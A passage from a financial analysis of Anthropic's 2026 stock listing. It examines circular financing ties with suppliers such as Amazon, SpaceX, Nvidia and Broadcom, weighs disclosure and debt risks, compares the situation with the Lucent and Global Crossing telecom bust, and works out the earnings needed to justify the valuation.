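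A seller also has to treat contracts with the same customer as one if it negotiated them as a package with a single commercial purpose. Amazon's April deals are an obvious candidate, because Amazon amended its cloud contract with Anthropic and tied its new funding to the delivery of capacity under that contract. Even if Amazon combined the deals, it would still have to separate the price of the shares from the price of the compute. Amazon's reported sales would change only if one of those prices differed from fair value.

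Full consolidation would have a much larger effect, because a company that controls another combines their accounts and removes all sales between them. Amazon states that it does not consolidate Anthropic because Amazon is not the "primary beneficiary", roughly the company that directs Anthropic's most important activities and has a large part of the gains or losses at stake. This is hard to dispute, since Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes and Anthropic's founders and trust control its board.

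Subtracting every investment from the investor's sales would also distort its accounts. Amazon has committed up to $25bn under its recent agreements, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110bn with Amazon. If Amazon subtracted the full $25bn from $110bn of sales, it would report $85bn and appear to have received its Anthropic shares for free. If it later sold them for $25bn, it would report a $25bn profit even though the shares had not risen in value.

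Separate disclosure would be more useful. If Amazon reported both its sales to Anthropic and its investment in Anthropic each quarter, readers could subtract one from the other. Amazon's first-quarter report mentions the cloud contract in the same note as the investment, but doesn't give a figure for the sales.

### Who names whom

Outsiders who want to connect the investments with the contracts have to compare many companies' filings. The eighteen ties that Cape Fear Advisors counted fall into four groups:

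- Both sides named the other in four cases: Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX.
- Only Anthropic named the partner in eight cases, including Nvidia, whose last filing to name Anthropic dates from November 2025.
- Only the partner named Anthropic in four cases, including Akamai.
- Neither side named the other in two cases. One is the cloud company CoreWeave, which announced its deal in a press release. The other is a right to buy shares in an unnamed data center landlord, which Anthropic values at $1.1bn.

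Partners were more likely to name Anthropic in filings if its contract was large compared with their own revenue. Akamai, Broadcom and SpaceX all named Anthropic in at least one filing. A year of the contract equals about 39% of revenue for Akamai and Broadcom, and about 63% for SpaceX. The Google contract equals about 4% of Alphabet's revenue and the Microsoft contract about 2% of Microsoft's, and neither company named Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Alphabet refers to "a private company." Amazon is the exception, because it named Anthropic although the contract equals 1.5% of its revenue.

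This pattern fits the rule that companies must disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. A contract worth 4% of revenue may well not be material. But the rule leaves a gap in disclosure when several companies each treat as minor a customer that is very important to the whole industry. The rule also works less well for the investments than for the contracts. Anthropic may be a small customer for Alphabet, but gains from revaluing private stakes, mainly its stake in Anthropic, made up almost half of Alphabet's profit in one quarter.

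Regulators sometimes question these judgments. In May 2026, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreement as a material contract.

### Why the largest partners can fall outside the related-party section

A prospectus has a section on the company's dealings with related parties, who might be able to influence the company for their own benefit. The SEC's definition covers directors, senior executives, their close relatives and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of *voting* shares. The section listing the main shareholders uses the same threshold.

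Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, so the definition of a related party leaves them out. Google's stake of roughly 14% would be well above the threshold if its shares carried votes. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the largest relationships in the prospectus fall outside the sections meant to show related parties.

The accounting rules on related parties are somewhat broader. They cover owners of more than 10% of the votes and anyone whose influence over a company's policies might keep it from fully pursuing its own interests. A critic could argue that Amazon and Google qualify, since Rijo lists both as investors in Anthropic, suppliers of its compute, sellers of its models and competitors. The counterargument is that Anthropic uses several suppliers, and that neither investor can outvote the founders or choose the board. Anthropic has to decide whether they qualify, and its auditor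 has to review that decision.

The suppliers may have given up their votes for reasons unrelated to disclosure, such as keeping Anthropic independent and avoiding merger review. Anthropic also describes their contracts and investments elsewhere in the prospectus and published several of the agreements. Critics argue that votes are a poor measure of influence over a company that cannot operate without its suppliers' chips, and that an investor who checks the related-party section for conflicts of interest will miss the most important ones. The critics have the better argument about the definition of a related party, but it doesn't show that Anthropic concealed anything.

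### Can a supplier raise its own profit?

A more direct accounting version of the loop argument is that a supplier can join a funding round at a higher price, then use that price to mark up the shares it already owns. Amazon put about $5bn into the May and June round. Assuming no more notes converted that quarter, its preferred shares gained about $50bn on paper, excluding the $10bn of new ones it bought. That gain was about ten times what it put into the round.

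This is less alarming than it would be if Amazon had set the price. Amazon's $5bn was only about 8% of the $65bn round, and most of the other investors had no cloud contracts to protect and would lose money if they overpaid. Anthropic also later set a price range for its listing that was well above the price in that round.

Amazon also cannot spend the gain on more data centers or more investments in AI labs without selling Anthropic shares or borrowing against them. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after buying property and equipment, was negative $42.4bn over the twelve months to September.

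The gain can still help Amazon indirectly if investors value the company by its net income and push up its share price. Investors can avoid this mistake fairly easily, because Amazon reports its operating income separately and names Anthropic as the main source of the gain. Alphabet's investors can also subtract investment gains from its profit, but they cannot tell how much of the combined $99.0bn depended on Anthropic.

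## Who is exposed if Anthropic buys less than planned?

Among the large suppliers, SpaceX would lose the most. A year of its contract with Anthropic is worth about 63% of its revenue, and Anthropic can stop paying by the middle of 2027. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose very little in sales, because Anthropic is a small customer for each of them and owes them minimum payments. Smaller cloud companies are more vulnerable because they have to borrow heavily to build what Anthropic has ordered, and their lenders would share the losses.

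### The chain from Nvidia to Anthropic

Green's example began with Nvidia's stake in SpaceX. Nvidia held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares on 30 June, worth nearly $21bn, according to a regulatory filing reported by Fortune (2026). TechSpot traces the shares to $10bn that Nvidia invested in xAI, Musk's AI company, in January 2026. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February and later listed on Nasdaq.

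The $10bn figure is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had planned to invest up to $2bn, and xAI did not publish what each investor paid. The $10bn figure is more plausible, because $2bn would have had to grow tenfold in six months to reach $21bn.

Nvidia owns only about 0.9% of SpaceX, which had about 13.6 billion shares in October, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The stake has also lost value. At the 24 November share price of $130.26, reported in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026), it would be worth about $16bn if Nvidia still held all its shares.

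The next claim was that SpaceX borrows to buy Nvidia's chips. An unofficial summary of SpaceX's prospectus, *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*, puts SpaceX's debt at about $23.3bn. This included a $20bn bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. The further $40bn that SpaceX was reportedly seeking would nearly triple its debt. But SpaceX had $51.3bn of cash on 30 September, up from $24.7bn at the end of 2025, so it could buy many chips without borrowing.

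Anthropic's rent is by far the largest of these sums, and it has grown quickly. SpaceX's May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), put it at $1.25bn a month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45bn over three years. Five months after the prospectus, the maximum rent was $120.5bn.

Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6bn in the third quarter, passing that of Starlink, its satellite internet business. Anthropic reportedly paid $5.03bn, about two-thirds of that AI revenue.

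The links in Green's chain are real, but Nvidia's money is too small to sustain it. At the full rate of $3.1bn a month, Anthropic will pay SpaceX more than $10bn every four months, and SpaceX depends much more on that rent than on anything Nvidia invested.

If Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX would still own the chips and owe its lenders. Nvidia would keep the money from chips it had already sold but lose later orders and part of the value of its investments.

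### Nvidia's commitments in both directions

Nvidia spent $58.1bn on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a slowdown would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings.

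Nvidia can afford to lose a lot on shares. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8bn for the latest quarter alone, about twice what it had spent on shares in nine months. Its promises are larger than its shareholdings:

- It has agreed to buy $390bn of supplies, up from $279bn a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).
- It has given $118bn of credit guarantees, of which $105bn supports a single data center project in Ohio.
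- It has made $32bn of future commitments to neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

These add up to the $540bn total in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Critics of circular financing mostly discuss the last two items, but the purchases from suppliers are more than twice as large as those two combined.

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so its products cost it about $29bn in the quarter. The $390bn would cover more than three years of costs at that rate, although some of it may be for other things. Like Anthropic, Nvidia has ordered far ahead on the assumption that demand will keep growing. If its customers cut their orders, it would have to sell those supplies more slowly or renegotiate with its chip and memory suppliers.

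Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia would help finance data centers only for select customers, and would first look closely at each company's strength and plans. Kisner expected "a little more conservatism" from her than from Jensen Huang.

More caution would protect Nvidia from bad debts but could reduce its sales. Hyperscalers bought $60.1bn of its data center products in the quarter, and all other customers, including neoclouds, bought $47.5bn. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026) that the hyperscalers are developing chips to replace Nvidia's. Neoclouds are not, but they need Nvidia's financial support. The non-hyperscaler share of data center sales fell from 45.3% to 44.1% as Nvidia tightened its terms, but the change is too small to prove that the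 terms caused it.

### Where the debt sits

Gibson gives no source for Green's claim that debt had risen from 9% to 32% of the hyperscalers' capital spending. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites an OECD estimate with similar figures, in which private credit's share of AI investment financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. But private credit means loans from investment funds, so the OECD measured something different and its estimate doesn't confirm Green's claim.

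Other figures in the July report support the direction of his claim. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt, the bonds of companies with good credit ratings. They issued more than 15% of the new investment-grade bonds sold in 2026 through early May. They also borrowed more through bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Most of the hyperscalers can carry this debt comfortably, because they entered the boom with little debt and have credit ratings of AA- or better. They can also raise money in other ways; Alphabet, for example, sold just under $85bn of new shares in the second quarter.

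Companies with weaker credit are also borrowing. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up about 1% of a leading index of US high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower is more likely to default. In the first half of 2026, they issued 41% of new high-yield bonds, excluding refinancing.

Debt makes a fall in rental income harder to withstand. Suppose a neocloud buys $10bn of chips, borrowing $8bn at 10% interest. It rents them out for $3bn a year and spends $700m on power and staff. After $800m of interest, it has $1.5bn left, enough to repay the loan in under five years. If its rental income halves, it has nothing left after interest and cannot repay any of the loan. A hyperscaler that bought the same chips with its own cash would still have $800m a year left after running costs, even after the same fall in income.

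The Bank of England found that lenders have mostly financed data center buildings and their facilities rather than the chips inside, often with loans of more than ten years. A building that cannot support the newest chips may lose its value before the loan is repaid. A data center landlord whose tenant leaves after five or six years could be left with an outdated building and half the loan to repay.

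Some of the borrowing, as in Broadcom's deals for Anthropic, is held by separate companies, so it does not appear in the accounts of the companies that use the equipment. The Bank notes that the risk of such debt depends on the quality of the leases and guarantees behind it. As of 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4bn of leases that had not yet started, so many lenders may be relying on its promise to pay rent. If investors doubted that promise, the debt could fall in value before Anthropic missed a payment.

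### The smaller cloud companies

Nscale, a British cloud company, is the most extreme case. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that one year of Nscale's Anthropic contract equals about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Nscale cannot build capacity on that scale from its own income, and the contract only requires it to make its best efforts to raise the money.

The harm to Nscale would depend heavily on timing. If Anthropic's prospects worsened before lenders committed, Nscale might never build the data centers. It would then lose most of its expected growth but keep its current business. If Anthropic missed a payment after Nscale had borrowed and built, Nscale could quickly fall behind on its own loans, because it would have large fixed debts and one dominant customer.

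Lambda's $34.9bn contract, which depends on Lambda securing its site, has a similar weakness. If Lambda failed, Nvidia, one of its backers, would also lose an investment and a buyer of its chips.

Akamai is an older and more diversified company, best known for delivering websites and video. Its contract with Anthropic is worth about $1.66bn a year, equal to 39% of Akamai's revenue, and could make Anthropic its largest customer. Akamai told investors that the agreement was "no longer immaterial in amount or significance to the Company".

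CoreWeave's exposure is harder to judge because its announcement of a deal with Anthropic does not show how much of its future income depends on that deal.

### If Anthropic halved its purchases

The table below uses ratios from Cape Fear Advisors for a simple stress test. The second column gives one year of each contract as a share of the supplier's revenue. The third shows what the supplier would lose if Anthropic bought half as much as planned and paid only for what it used. The last column takes account of the contract terms.

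| Supplier | Yearly contract ÷ revenue | Loss if purchases halve | Loss after contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% | 0.8% | None while Anthropic pays its minimum |
| Microsoft | 2.1% | 1.1% | None while Anthropic pays, if Microsoft delivers |
| Alphabet | 4.1% | 2.1% | None while Anthropic pays its minimum |
| Broadcom | 39% | 20% | None while Anthropic pays its rent |
| Akamai | 39% | 20% | Up to 20%; exit terms not stated |
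| SpaceX | 63% | 32% | Up to 63% if Anthropic leaves entirely |
| Nscale | About 2,300% | About 11.5 times revenue | Lost growth if Nscale has not yet built |

The percentages compare future contracts with the suppliers' current revenue. For example, deliveries under Broadcom's largest chip deal for Anthropic start in 2027, so losing it would reduce Broadcom's growth more than its current sales.

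The even halving in the third column is also unrealistic, because Anthropic would cut where its contracts allow. Spread evenly over their terms, the seven contracts cost about $113bn a year, counting SpaceX at its full rate and Broadcom's leases at $32bn. Halving that would require saving about $56bn a year. Ending the SpaceX contract would save $37bn, a third of the annual cost. Anthropic could save the other $19bn only if suppliers failed to deliver or agreed to new terms, or if it did not pay them.

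Most of Anthropic's first cut would therefore fall on SpaceX, which could lose up to $37bn a year in rent. Its $51.3bn of cash would cover less than a year and a half of that rent. SpaceX would save some power and maintenance costs on idle chips, but it would still have to make payments on the debt it took on to buy them.

The other suppliers' protection depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. If Anthropic stopped buying from SpaceX and its revenue fell to about $34bn a year, half its third-quarter rate, it would still owe Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom an average of about $66bn a year. It would also spend about $18bn a year on other running costs. Its $146.6bn of liquidity would cover the resulting shortfall of about $50bn a year for almost three years.

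That estimate leaves out landlords and smaller suppliers, and it counts a credit line that Anthropic might not be able to use in a crisis. But it suggests that the largest suppliers would have time to slow construction or find other tenants before Anthropic ran out of money.

Broadcom would be in a much worse position than the three cloud providers. It would lose a large customer and have to honor its promises to the lenders behind Anthropic's leases. It might also hold billions of dollars of unpaid Anthropic notes.

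Amazon has far more to lose on its investment in Anthropic than on its cloud contract. Six months of Anthropic's minimum purchases under the contract come to about $5.5bn. If Anthropic's value halved, Amazon's $238.7bn position would lose about $119bn, more than twenty times as much. Most of that loss would reverse earlier paper gains, so Amazon could still pay its bills. Its investors would probably notice the loss long before they noticed any missing cloud revenue.

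### The Bank of England's warnings

Green cited the Bank of England on "circular arrangements." The Bank wrote in July that AI companies' revenue *forecasts* may reflect "circular financing arrangements", which create "self-reinforcing capital loops."

The Bank's concern is therefore mostly about expected earnings, and it did not accuse anyone of inflating past sales. It listed circular financing as one of several weaknesses, along with borrowing kept outside companies' main accounts and the whole supply chain's dependence on spending by five hyperscalers. It said that together these make bad news more likely to lower earnings expectations at many AI companies at once.

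Bank staff also estimated how a collapse in AI valuations could affect the UK. In their scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest companies pay to borrow, compared with safe government bonds, rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of the fall in output and lower share prices for about 36%.

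The Bank did not predict a banking crisis, because UK banks had proved resilient in earlier tests that covered economic damage of this size. The scenario supports the critics on a narrower point, that AI debt could hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI by raising their borrowing costs.

The warnings have become sharper over the past year. In December 2025, the Bank of England expected companies to finance about half of AI infrastructure spending externally, mostly through debt (*Financial Stability Report*, 2025). Governor Andrew Bailey then warned that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a market correction (TechRadar, *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*). In October 2026, the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial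 Sector*, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), published a week after Anthropic's listing, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." It said the growing connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. But it found that little trouble had spread between markets so far, despite repeated swings in expectations for AI companies' earnings.

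### Could someone else rent the capacity?

Suppliers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that computing is scarce, so someone else would probably take any capacity Anthropic gave up. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts support this, since they show it paid a premium for short-term compute. The Bank of England also noted shortages and continuing demand for older chips, which suggests used equipment keeps some of its value.

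SpaceX already has a second large tenant. Google agreed to pay it $920m a month from October for about 110,000 chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That is about $8,400 per chip per month. To rent out everything Anthropic uses at the same price, SpaceX would need demand equivalent to another 370,000 chips, or more than three new tenants of Google's size.

The Google contract shows that Google wanted new capacity, but it does not show that anyone would pay as much for chips that Anthropic had used and given up. Cape Fear Advisors infer that SpaceX had not yet installed Google's chips when it signed, because it would otherwise have charged the full rate at once. Google could also leave, or take fewer chips at a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a September delivery deadline.

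SpaceX could also use the chips to train its own Grok models, but this would bring in no extra revenue unless Grok attracted more paying customers.

SpaceX could lose a large share of its revenue even if it found new tenants for Anthropic's capacity. If it rented out all of that capacity at a 30% discount, it would lose about 19% of its revenue, compared with 63% if it found no tenants. If it rented out only half at that discount, it would lose about 41%.

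Broadcom's systems for Anthropic would be harder to sell or lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, which almost every AI company can use. The systems use TPUs, and a new user would need software that runs well on them. Google is the obvious candidate, but with only one likely buyer, Broadcom and its lenders would have little power over the price.

How well the reply holds up depends mostly on why Anthropic is buying less. If its customers have moved to OpenAI or Google, those companies need more compute and have a reason to rent the capacity Anthropic gives up. Suppliers then lose some time and perhaps some income, but demand remains. If businesses have decided that AI is not worth its price, every lab needs less compute at once. Suppliers would be looking for tenants while other labs were also giving up capacity and data centers ordered during the boom were still opening.

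## How far does the comparison with the telecom boom hold?

The comparison fits Anthropic's suppliers better than it fits Anthropic. Some suppliers have promised customers at least as much credit, relative to their sales, as a leading telecom equipment maker had before the crash of 2001. But Anthropic earns more from its customers than it spends on computing, and many of those customers want more capacity than it provides. Nothing known about Anthropic's contracts closely resembles the accounting scandals of that period at Global Crossing and Qwest.

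### Lucent and Nortel lent to their customers

Lucent Technologies, a former part of AT&T, made network equipment for phone and internet companies. Its customers included young carriers such as Winstar that competed with the established phone companies. Lucent told investors in its *Form 10-K* (2001) that some customers would consider a supplier's bid only if it came with long-term financing.

By September 2000, Lucent had promised customers $8.1bn in loans and guarantees, equal to 28% of its $28.9bn revenue that year. Customers had drawn only $2.0bn of this, or 7% of revenue.

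Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and the Australian carrier One.Tel failed the following month. By September, Lucent's customers had drawn $3.0bn in financing, and Lucent had set aside $2.1bn to cover expected losses on it. Its yearly charge for bad debts and customer financing rose from $66m in 1999 to $2.2bn in 2001. Rating agencies cut its debt to junk, which shut it out of some kinds of borrowing.

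Lost sales hurt Lucent Technologies more than bad loans to its customers did. Revenue fell by 26% in fiscal 2001 and by another 42% in 2002, according to the company's *Annual Report 2002* (2002). Gross profit fell by $9.7bn in 2001 alone, more than four times that year's charge for bad debts and customer financing.

About half of the US decline came from Lucent's largest customers, including AT&T and Verizon. These were established companies with their own revenue, so Lucent would probably have had a severe slump even if it had never lent to a startup. But Lucent also said that stricter lending had reduced its sales, which suggests that its loans had supported some of the demand.

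The Canadian equipment maker Nortel had $4.1bn of credit commitments to customers at the end of 2000 and cut them to $2.8bn within three months, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. It had extended $150m of credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4m, or 14 cents for each dollar of that credit. In June 2001, Nortel set aside $300m for bad debts, Euromoney reported. Euromoney also reported that Nokia lost more than $3bn of market value in a day on news that a Turkish customer had defaulted on a $719m loan.

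Lucent and Nortel both provided vendor financing. They sold real equipment to customers who wanted it, but many of those customers had overestimated how much traffic they could sell.

### Global Crossing and Qwest swapped capacity

Global Crossing and Qwest owned fiber-optic networks and sold other carriers long-term rights to use them. When such sales became harder, both companies turned to swaps, buying capacity from carriers that also bought capacity from them.

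Global Crossing made nine swaps in the first quarter of 2001 and fourteen in the second. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Global Crossing Ltd* (2005), the swaps provided 23% and then 32% of "Cash Revenue," a measure the company had defined itself.

If Global Crossing sold a carrier $100m of capacity for 20 years and bought $100m in return, standard accounting would show $5m of revenue a year and a similar yearly cost, leaving almost no profit. The company's Cash Revenue measure would include the whole $100m at once and ignore the purchase. Without its capacity swaps, Global Crossing would have missed analysts' forecasts in the first quarter and fallen much further short in the second. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, after running up $12.4bn of debt to build its network, as the Los Angeles Business Journal reported.

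The SEC found Global Crossing's disclosure inadequate but did not charge the company with fraud, and it settled without admitting or denying the findings. Global Crossing had told investors how much capacity it bought from its own customers, but had not explained that some of its sales depended on those purchases or that the swaps did not improve its liquidity.

Qwest's case was more serious. The SEC (2004) accused it of fraudulently recording more than $3.8bn of revenue between 1999 and 2002, a total that includes more than the swaps. The SEC said Qwest had backdated contracts, kept side agreements secret and presented one-time sales as recurring revenue. Some employees called these sales the company's "heroin." Qwest paid a $250m penalty, also without admitting the allegations.

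The swaps come closest to round-tripping, although some of the capacity may have been useful. Qwest also invested in many of its own vendors, which is cross-ownership. The swaps may have fed a valuation loop too, by helping both companies meet the expectations their share prices depended on.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic buys compute it doesn't want in return for investment. The closest resemblance is in the cash flow statements. Global Crossing counted the money it received in capacity swaps as operating cash flow and the money it paid as investment. Amazon's receipts from Anthropic and its purchases of Anthropic shares would normally fall into the same two categories, so its operating cash flow alone would make the relationship look too favorable. But Amazon gets shares that it can eventually sell, while Global Crossing got capacity that it could not afford to connect to its network.

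### The buyers' revenue

Lucent's customers faced slowing revenue just as raising money became harder. Anthropic is in a much stronger position, with revenue well above its compute bill in the first nine months of 2026.

Its customers' finances are harder to judge. Companies spent $177bn on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the figure does not measure whether the spending paid off. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that only 10% of the organizations surveyed had a finance-reviewed figure for the return on their AI infrastructure. Most of the others may be getting good value, but they could later find that they are not.

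The heaviest users already show signs of slower spending. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites transaction data from more than 85,000 US businesses, in which AI spending by the biggest spenders peaked in July.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda are the closest match for Winstar. On the day of Anthropic's listing, the analyst Nick Patience noted that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, which means lenders see a substantial risk of default. He also reported that Lambda had missed a deadline for its data center lease, which allows Anthropic to terminate its $34.9bn contract with Lambda.

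### The use of installed capacity

By 2002, Lucent was listing "network overcapacity" among the reasons its customers had stopped buying. AI companies, by contrast, were short of computing capacity in 2026. In April, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that compute was "a constraint across the entire industry." The Decoder reported that GitHub introduced new limits on its coding assistant that month. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while demand for its coding tool surged.

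The shortage continued into the autumn. In a November survey by Futurum, which Patience published, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

The survey counted plan allowances as well as capacity caps, so some of these companies may only have needed a more expensive subscription. The gap between Claude and its rivals suggests that part of the shortage is specific to Anthropic. If so, some customers could move to a competitor before Anthropic's new capacity arrives.

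In VentureBeat's survey, by contrast, 81% of organizations running AI in production said that the GPUs they use, the chips that do most AI computing, sit idle at least half the time. Chips can be idle this often and still be in short supply at busy times. A company that uses its chips only during a 40-hour working week leaves them idle 76% of the time, yet it may not have enough during those hours. Anthropic's demand also has peaks, and in the spring the company temporarily doubled usage limits during quieter hours. Still, the survey shows that chips can be sold without being fully used, and better scheduling could meet some future demand without new chips.

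### The lenders' finances

The table compares Lucent's promises to all its customers with Nvidia's guarantees and neocloud commitments, and with Broadcom's support for Anthropic alone.

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 | Broadcom, for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and other support promised | $8.1bn | $150bn | At least $72bn |
| Yearly revenue | $28.9bn | About $463bn | About $83bn |
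| Support as share of revenue | 28% | 32% | About 87% |

Nvidia's revenue figure is its latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Broadcom's is an estimate based on its Anthropic leases, which average about $32bn a year and equal 39% of its revenue. Broadcom's $72bn is the $42bn note facility plus the $30bn of debt it backs in the Apollo deal, and excludes its support for the $63bn deal announced in October.

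Nvidia has promised slightly more than Lucent did relative to sales, but it can afford much larger losses. Lucent's promises were almost six times its yearly profit from continuing operations, while Nvidia's are less than one year's profit, which Gibson put at more than $190bn. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have large businesses outside AI and much better credit ratings than Lucent had after its downgrades.

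By this measure, Broadcom is more exposed than Lucent was, and to a single customer. Broadcom would lose the full $72bn only if Anthropic drew all the notes and both the notes and the chips behind the debt became worthless. But Lucent's customers had drawn only a quarter of the credit it had promised them in September 2000, and they drew more as conditions worsened.

According to Patience, Nvidia's stricter terms require neoclouds to secure their own financing and have capacity running before Nvidia's support starts. Lucent's experience suggests that Nvidia will lose some sales as a result.

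### Loans against shares

Lucent mostly promised loans, while Amazon and Google hold much of their investment in Anthropic as shares. A company cannot default on its shares, so a bad year would not force Anthropic to repay that money. But in a bankruptcy, Amazon and Google would lose more than if they had lent the money, because lenders are paid before shareholders. If NETtel's lenders had held shares instead, they would probably have received nothing, rather than part of the $21.4m.

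Shares therefore make a collapse less likely but more costly for the supplier. They also protect Anthropic only partly, because it owes minimum payments for compute even in bad years. The newer arrangements look more like Lucent's, since Broadcom provides credit through notes and backs loans from outside investors.

### How long the equipment keeps its value

Contracts for fiber capacity often ran for more than 20 years, whereas Anthropic's chip leases last about five. A fiber network could stand idle for its first five years and still have three-quarters of its useful life left, but a chip left idle that long would be past its most useful years, and newer chips would probably do the same work more cheaply.

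Owners of unused AI chips therefore have less time to wait for demand to recover. The chips have held their value well so far, and The Decoder reported rising GPU prices in 2026, but those prices depend on the shortage.

The short life of chips would also help end a glut. If companies stopped replacing them, much of the surplus would disappear within a few years, whereas unused fiber can hold down prices for decades. Data center buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so their owners face a risk closer to that of the telecom companies.

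### Does a shortage today say anything about 2030?

A shortage in 2026 shows that companies did not order too much capacity in 2024 and 2025, but it is very weak evidence about whether they are ordering too much now for 2029 or 2030.

Global Crossing told investors in May 2001 that it was buying capacity partly because it expected shortages in some markets. It went bankrupt less than nine months later. Its statement is weak evidence that capacity was scarce, because the company was explaining its swaps at the time, but it shows how easily a company can use expected shortages to justify buying more. Lucent's revenue grew in fiscal 2000, then fell by a quarter the next year.

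A shortage can become a glut without any fall in demand. Suppose customers want 130 units of compute and suppliers can provide only 100. If supply grows by 60% a year and demand by 30%, after three years suppliers can provide 410 units but customers want only 286, so 30% of the capacity is idle. Demand would have to grow by about 47% a year to use all of that capacity.

The blogger Martin Alderson expects the compute shortage to worsen through 2027 and ease from 2028, as new chip factories open. More than 90% of Anthropic's $900.9bn of commitments is due after September 2027. If Alderson is right, Anthropic will make most of these payments when compute is easier to get and probably cheaper.

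### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denied in a November 2025 memo to analysts that it engages in vendor financing, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* adds that Nvidia explained why investors should not compare it to WorldCom, Lucent or Enron. Nvidia said that its investments are small relative to its sales and that customers pay for its chips in about 53 days, according to AllMind AI's *Nvidia hits back at short seller as leaked memo goes public*, whereas vendor loans typically run for years.

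Lucent could have made the first argument too. Shortly before the crash, its customers had drawn loans and guarantees worth only 7% of its revenue, but this did not protect it.

The 53-day figure measures how quickly Nvidia gets paid, but Nvidia can still lose money afterward if it guaranteed the customer's loan. For example, a neocloud might borrow $1bn from a bank with Nvidia's guarantee and pay Nvidia for chips within 53 days. If the neocloud fails a year later and the bank recovers only $600m, Nvidia owes the bank $400m. Lucent had $1.4bn of guarantees in September 2000, and Nvidia had $118bn by October 2026.

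Nvidia has a stronger case when it denies accounting fraud, and its profits would absorb losses that crippled Lucent. But Lucent's largest customers also cut their spending. Hyperscalers now buy more than half of Nvidia's data center products, and they could cut their spending too, even if Nvidia had never financed a customer.

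## What would Anthropic have to earn to justify its valuation?

To justify its listing price of $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5tn, Anthropic would have to earn roughly $156bn a year after tax by 2036. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft each earned less than that in their latest full financial years. With a profit margin of 25%, Anthropic would need about $620bn of revenue, nine times its third-quarter rate. These figures assume that investors want a 10% annual return and will pay 25 times earnings in 2036, and other reasonable assumptions would change them a lot.

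### From a price to a profit

A simple formula connects a company's value today with its future profit:

value today = future revenue × profit margin × earnings multiple ÷ (1 + required return)^years

The profit margin is the share of revenue left after all costs and tax. The earnings multiple is what investors pay for each dollar of yearly profit. The required return is the yearly gain they want for taking the risk, and they also use it to convert future money into today's money. At a required return of 10% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 39 cents now.

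If Anthropic's $1.5tn valuation grew 10% a year for ten years, the company would be worth $3.89tn in 2036. At 25 times earnings, it would need to earn $156bn a year. At a 25% profit margin, that would require $622bn in annual revenue.

The multiple of 25 is the average for the large companies in the Nasdaq 100 index, based on expected earnings, according to *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026). The 25% margin is slightly below Apple's 27%. The next table varies only the margin.

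| Profit margin | Revenue needed in 2036 | Yearly growth from the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,556bn | 37% |
| 15% | $1,037bn | 31% |
| 25% | $622bn | 25% |
| 35% | $445bn | 21% |

Lowering the multiple from 25 to 15 has the same effect as lowering the margin from 25% to 15%, because the formula multiplies the two. If investors want a return of 13% a year instead of 10%, the revenue needed at a 25% margin rises to $815bn.

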